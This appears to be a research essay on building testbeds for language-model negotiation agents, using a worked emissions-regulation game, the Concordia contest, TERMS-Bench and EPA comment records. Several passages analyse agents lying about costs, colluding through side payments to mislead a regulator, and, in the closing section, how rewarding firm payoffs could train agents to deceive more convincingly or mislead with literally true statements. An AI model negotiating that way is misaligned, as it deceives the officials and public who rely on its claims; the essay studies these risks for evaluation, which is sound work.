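A regulator that ignores the claims and always offers 19 averages 89. Believing the firms is therefore the better policy as long as fewer than half of the low-cost ones lie. A regulator that trusts firms may be right to do so, and researchers can use scripted firms to test whether it is gullible. The regulator should believe claims of high cost if 20 per cent of the low-cost scripts lie (91.4 against 89), but ignore them if 80 per cent do (86.6 against 89). To tell the two situations apart, it would need to see how often past firms lied.

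Inspection gives a firm a reason to be honest. If an inspector audits one firm in five, a fine of more than 20 for a false claim costs the firm more on average than the 4 it gains from the claim. The inspector can also check whether the firm made the cut it promised. At the same audit rate, a fine of 15 for each missing unit costs a cheating firm an average of 3 per unit. That deters a low-cost firm, which saves 2 for each unit it doesn't cut, but not a high-cost firm, which saves 4.

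With this fine, a high-cost firm can accept the offer of 19, cut nothing and expect to pay 57 in fines, which is better than losing 70 in court. Accepting the offer therefore no longer shows that a firm's costs are low. Someone who added the fine only to measure broken promises would misread acceptances unless they solved the game again.

### What the log measures

Take the version without inspection and suppose the software has recorded these six invented games:

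| Game | True cost | Claimed cost | Offer | Reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 | Accepts | The false claim gained the firm 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 19 | Accepts | The false claim gained nothing |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 19 | Accepts | The firm told the truth |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Refuses | The regulator did not act on a true claim and lost 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 19 | Refuses | The firm lost 2 by refusing |
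| 6 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Accepts | The firm lost 6 by accepting |

Low-cost firms made a false claim in three of their four games. Firms made the wrong decision on the final offer in two of the six games, once by refusing a good offer and once by accepting a bad one. The agreement rate of four in six counts game 6 as a success, although that firm would have been better off in court. With more games, researchers could also compare the offers that follow claims of high and low cost to measure how much the regulator relies on what firms tell it.

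Researchers can tell from the log that a claim was false, but not why the agent made it. The agent may have lied for profit, misread its own cost, or complained about costs because it does so whenever it plays a company. To test for the profit motive, researchers can add games in which the firm knows that the regulator has to offer 17 whatever the firm claims, so lying gains nothing. If false claims are rarer in those games, the agent was probably lying for profit in the original ones. If they are just as common, they have another cause.

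Free conversation is harder to score than a claim chosen from a list. A firm that writes "our equipment is old and upgrades are difficult" gives no figure but may still mislead the regulator. People or another model would have to judge such statements, and the researchers would have to report how often the judges agreed. The offers, replies and payoffs need no such judgement, which is the main reason to record them separately from the messages.

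### A second firm and a citizens' group

Suppose the regulator then negotiates with a second firm. If the two firms' costs are unrelated, the regulator just solves the same problem twice. But if both use the same equipment and therefore have the same cost, the first firm's reply is informative. The regulator can offer the first firm 19, learn the cost from the reply, and then offer the second firm 19 or 17 accordingly. On average it gets

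(95q + 65(1 − q)) + (95q + 85(1 − q)) = 150 + 40q

Offering 17 to both firms gives it 170. The higher first offer is therefore worth making when q exceeds 1/2, a lower threshold than the 2/3 for a single firm.

The firms can defeat this strategy by colluding. A low-cost first firm that refuses 19 expects to lose 40 in court instead of 38, which leaves it 2 worse off. The second firm then gets an offer of 17 and saves 4. If it pays the first firm 3 for refusing, each ends up 1 better off, at the regulator's expense. The log would clearly show a refusal that hurts the firm that made it, followed by a payment from the firm that benefited. Games in which the firms cannot talk to or pay each other would show how often such refusals happen by mistake.

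Suppose there is again only one firm, but a citizens' group can sue if it thinks the agreed cut is too small. Each unit cut is worth 1 to the group, and a lawsuit costs it 3. The group wins one case in four, and when it wins, the court raises the cut to 30. For simplicity, the lawsuit costs the regulator and the firm nothing. If the group sues over a cut of 17, it gains 1/4 × (30 − 17) − 3 = 0.25 on average. If it sues over a cut of 19, it loses 0.25 on average, so it sues only over the smaller cut.

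If a firm agrees to cut 17 units, the possible lawsuit raises its average cut to 20.25 units, which would cost a low-cost firm 40.5 and a high-cost firm 81. Both would now rather refuse the agreement and go to court with the regulator. A low-cost firm no longer gains from pretending to have high costs, but an honest high-cost firm can't accept either offer.

The regulator could save that deal by offering 13. The group would sue over this offer too, making the average cut 17.25, and the high-cost firm would expect to lose 69 rather than 70. But a low-cost firm that falsely claimed high costs would get the same offer and expect to lose only 34.5, which is 3.5 less than under an honest agreement at 19, so it would again benefit from lying. These results would be hard to guess without working through the payoffs.

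Some of these decisions can still be solved exactly in a larger game. A program can work backward from the last move if the offers, claims and payments all come from short lists and the parties move in a fixed order. The group's decision to sue depends only on the agreed cut. The firm's final reply depends on its cost, the offer and what the group will do. Nothing said beforehand affects either calculation, because talk doesn't change the payoffs.

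The regulator's best offer depends on how much a firm's claim reveals. A program can compute this offer if the firms are scripted to lie at a known rate. When language models play the firms, researchers must estimate that rate from many games. Collusion adds another difficulty, because a game that allows side payments may have several equilibria. Researchers can then use the log to judge whether an agent responded well to what the others did, but not to determine which equilibrium the group should have reached.

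### Concordia and its contest

Google DeepMind's open-source library Concordia could run a game like this. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes its current design. A participant can be a person, a company, a government agency or a court, and designers build each one from interchangeable components. A Game Master, built the same way, determines what happens when the participants act. Each component can combine ordinary code with calls to a language model, so a designer could program the court's verdict and the legal costs and leave the conversation to the models.

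The library leaves that choice to the designer. Vezhnevets and colleagues intend the library for comparing AI systems, telling stories and modelling societies, but a Game Master with wide discretion suits stories much better than comparisons. The modular design also helps researchers locate failures. If an agent negotiates badly, they can replace its planning component, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent improves.

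A contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference used Concordia to test how well agents cooperate in unfamiliar situations (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. In the five types of scenario, agents decided whether to strike as workers, negotiated an alliance against raiders as village elders, haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, and played classic dilemmas on a reality show. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

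The contest had several of the features in the table above. Teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on 14 withheld ones. Copies of a team's agent were the majority in some games, and in others they were a minority among players the organisers had designed, such as naive altruists and conditional cooperators. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent".

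Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the withheld ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents by tuning them to the practice scenarios. This is the strongest practical argument for withholding scenarios, because if the organisers had published them all, they might have mistaken the tuning for skill.

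Changing the partners also changed the ranking. The organisers rated agents on the Elo scale used in chess. The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first, with 1,588 points, came last, behind the baseline. The winner had ranked fourth, with 1,564. By the usual Elo formula, an agent with a 24-point lead would win about 53 per cent of the time, so their original order meant little. The leader's fall to last place is harder to dismiss, although six agents running on one small model are too few to show how often such reversals happen.

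Two features of the contest would need to change for policy tests. A language model assigned the scores after reading the Game Master's outcomes, so an error by either could affect an agent's result. In the emissions game, a program would add up the payoffs instead. The contest also rewarded gains that the players achieved together. Two firms that jointly misled their regulator could therefore score well, so a policy test has to count the harm to everyone else.

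### A scripted partner that talks

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which an agent negotiates one price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated partner has a private limit on the price it will accept, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A program chooses the partner's offers and replies, and a language model only puts them into words, so a friendly or threatening message can't change the price the program has already chosen.

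Because the researchers wrote the partner's rules, they can compute how well an agent could have done. They call this using the environment as the verifier, instead of having a human or a language model judge the negotiation afterwards. Thirteen models each played 1,800 games, including some where no price was acceptable to both sides.

All the models except GPT-4o-mini agreed a price in at least 95 per cent of the games where a deal was possible, but the value of those deals varied widely. If a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will accept as little as 60, they have 40 to divide. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69 per cent of this amount on average, GPT-5.5 61 per cent and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52 per cent, although Doubao reached the most agreements. GPT-4o-mini captured 19 per cent, less than the 39 per cent captured by a simple program that moved 30 per cent closer to its own limit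 with each offer.

Zhang and colleagues also investigated why the agents fell short by giving some the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden characteristics and telling others exactly what those characteristics were. The probabilities barely helped Claude Opus 4.7, but with the exact characteristics its results matched the computed best play. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, so it apparently could not use the information. The same method would work for the emissions regulator. If the regulator still offered 17 after learning that the firm's cost was 2, its problem would be in choosing an offer rather than in judging the firm's honesty.

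How the agents responded to the partner's tone is another reason to keep messages and acts separate. All 13 models did slightly worse when the partner's messages gave informative clues about its stance than when the clues were muted. The difference was 1 to 6 percentage points of the amount available. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a friendly partner and reacting badly to pressure.

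TERMS-Bench can't replace a test of lying, however. The formulas for the partner's replies use the offers, the time left and the agent's pattern of concessions, but not whether the partner believes what the agent tells it, so an agent would gain nothing by inventing a rival bidder. A policy version needs scripts that respond to claims, such as one for a regulator that believes a fixed share of them.

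### Commitments that nobody can withdraw

Besides their climate negotiation games, Benac and colleagues built a generator of fictional games, which could supply larger negotiations. In these games, each possible promise is either made or not, players can't withdraw a promise once they make it, and they get their payoffs only at the end. Researchers can vary how far the players' interests conflict, how many promises each goal requires and whether partial progress counts. They can also add a "poison pill", an offer that looks attractive but leads to a large loss later. In the emissions game, this could be a deal on one plant that weakens the firm's position in court over the other plants.

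The generator's main gap for policy work is that players cannot break promises. Its default score also sums all players' gains, so a large gain for one can hide a loss for another. Both are easy to change. The generator could let a player turn a switch off in exchange for a penalty, and it could report each party's payoff separately, including the payoffs of people who are not players.

A harder problem is the size of the games. The researchers found exact solutions only for games in which each of ten players had one or two possible promises. With two each, there are 20 promises that can each be made or not, which gives about a million combinations (2²⁰). In the larger games, each player had five, which gives about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰). For these games, the researchers could only compare methods with one another and with a baseline in which nobody negotiates. Two programs trained by reinforcement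 learning did worse than that baseline.

### What rulemaking records can supply

The numbers in the emissions game are invented, but public records could make some of them more realistic. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) collected 786,197 public comments sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2010 and 2022 and examined 36 rulemakings in detail. It divided each proposed rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and checked what became of each one in the final rule.

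Obligations that at least five commenters addressed changed 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for the rest. But this difference was no longer statistically clear when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. Obligations with at least one opponent changed 62.3 per cent of the time, and those with at least one supporter changed 68.3 per cent of the time. Some obligations had both. Commenters addressed only 5.6 per cent of the obligations, so most changes affected parts of a rule that no comment in the sample discussed.

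These figures are a useful check on a simulated agency. One that changes a rule only when someone objects behaves very differently from the EPA. The records are less reliable on how much a rule changed. The software compared the wording of the two versions and classed 58 heavily discussed obligations as having only editorial changes. After people read and reclassified the obligations, only 15 remained in that group. A designer could use the data to set how often obligations change, but should not rely on the software's labels for how important the changes are.

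The records also lack most of what the emissions game needs, because a public comment doesn't reveal the firm's true cost or the worst deal it would accept. The dataset doesn't cover lobbying or private meetings either. Court records could help estimate legal costs and the chance of winning, but cases reach a judgment only when the two sides fail to settle, so those cases may not be typical. The dated votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings that Le and colleagues gathered would help in choosing which parties to include.

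### How many games are enough?

A single negotiation can produce hundreds of messages, but they aren't hundreds of independent observations. One aggressive opening can set the tone for everything that follows, so the unit of analysis should be the game. If each of N games contains m messages, and ρ is the correlation between messages from the same game, they are worth about

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

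independent observations. With 20 games of 50 messages each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 messages are worth about 39. Fan and Yao faced a similar problem with real rules, because their 12,243 proposed obligations came from only 29 rulemakings.

Many of the experiments with agents ran ten games or fewer per condition. If low-cost firms lie in seven games out of ten, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers need roughly 90 games in each condition. Rare situations require more games. If only one firm in five has high costs, it takes about 450 games to get 90 with a high-cost firm. Researchers would need fewer games if they ran extra high-cost ones and gave them less weight in the averages.

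Repeating one game many times won't help much if the model gives nearly the same answers each time, so a testbed should also vary the costs, the court's odds and the wording of the prompt. TERMS-Bench gives every model the same set of games, which makes comparisons more precise because every model faces the same hard games. It also has longer sessions, in which agents carry their cash from one deal to the next, and these can quickly shrink the sample. Grok 4.20's survival rate of 75 per cent comes from four sessions, one of which ended in bankruptcy.

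### Realism against solvability

Zhang and colleagues deliberately put diagnostic control ahead of realism. One objection is that this makes a test easy to score but irrelevant. No real regulator chooses between two offers, and a firm's lawyers would spend months disputing what counts as a unit. The model's training data may also include similar textbook exercises.

The objection is a good reason not to stop at the small game. A sensible testbed would start with a version of the negotiation that a program can solve, then add one realistic feature at a time while keeping the payoffs the same. If an agent plays the small game well and then fails when researchers add free conversation, the conversation is the likely cause. An agent that started with the full negotiation could have failed for many reasons.

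Researchers can then check whether the ranking of the models stays the same after each addition. TERMS-Bench includes one such check, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The ranking of eleven models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. This is encouraging, as it shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the prices. But the simulated partner followed the same rules in both versions, so it is still unclear whether the ranking would hold against people. Zhang and colleagues leave studies with human participants to future work.

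### Training a better liar

A testbed that scores negotiations automatically can also be used to train negotiators. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for the firm's payoff in the emissions game. Each false claim that the regulator believes earns the agent 4 points, so training will tend to make such claims more frequent and more convincing. Vezhnevets and colleagues list producing training data as one use of Concordia. Benac and colleagues warn that negotiation methods could be used for "strategic manipulation", and Fan and Yao acknowledge that a well-resourced group could search their results for tactics associated with favourable outcomes.

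The same environment could train regulators to recognise false claims, or firms to bargain hard without making them. Penalising false statements would help, but an agent could learn to mislead with literally true statements, like the one about old equipment. The penalty would have to depend on what the regulator believes, which is much harder to measure than a wrong number.

Keeping the emissions game secret would achieve little, since anyone can rebuild it in an afternoon. The more dangerous parts are a large collection of realistic scenarios and simulated officials whose responses to pressure and flattery closely match those of real officials. The operator of a testbed could publish the rules, the scoring code and a set of practice games, and run the withheld scenarios on its own computers. Withholding the scenarios would also keep developers from tuning their agents to the test. However,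 outside researchers would have to apply for access before they could check the results.
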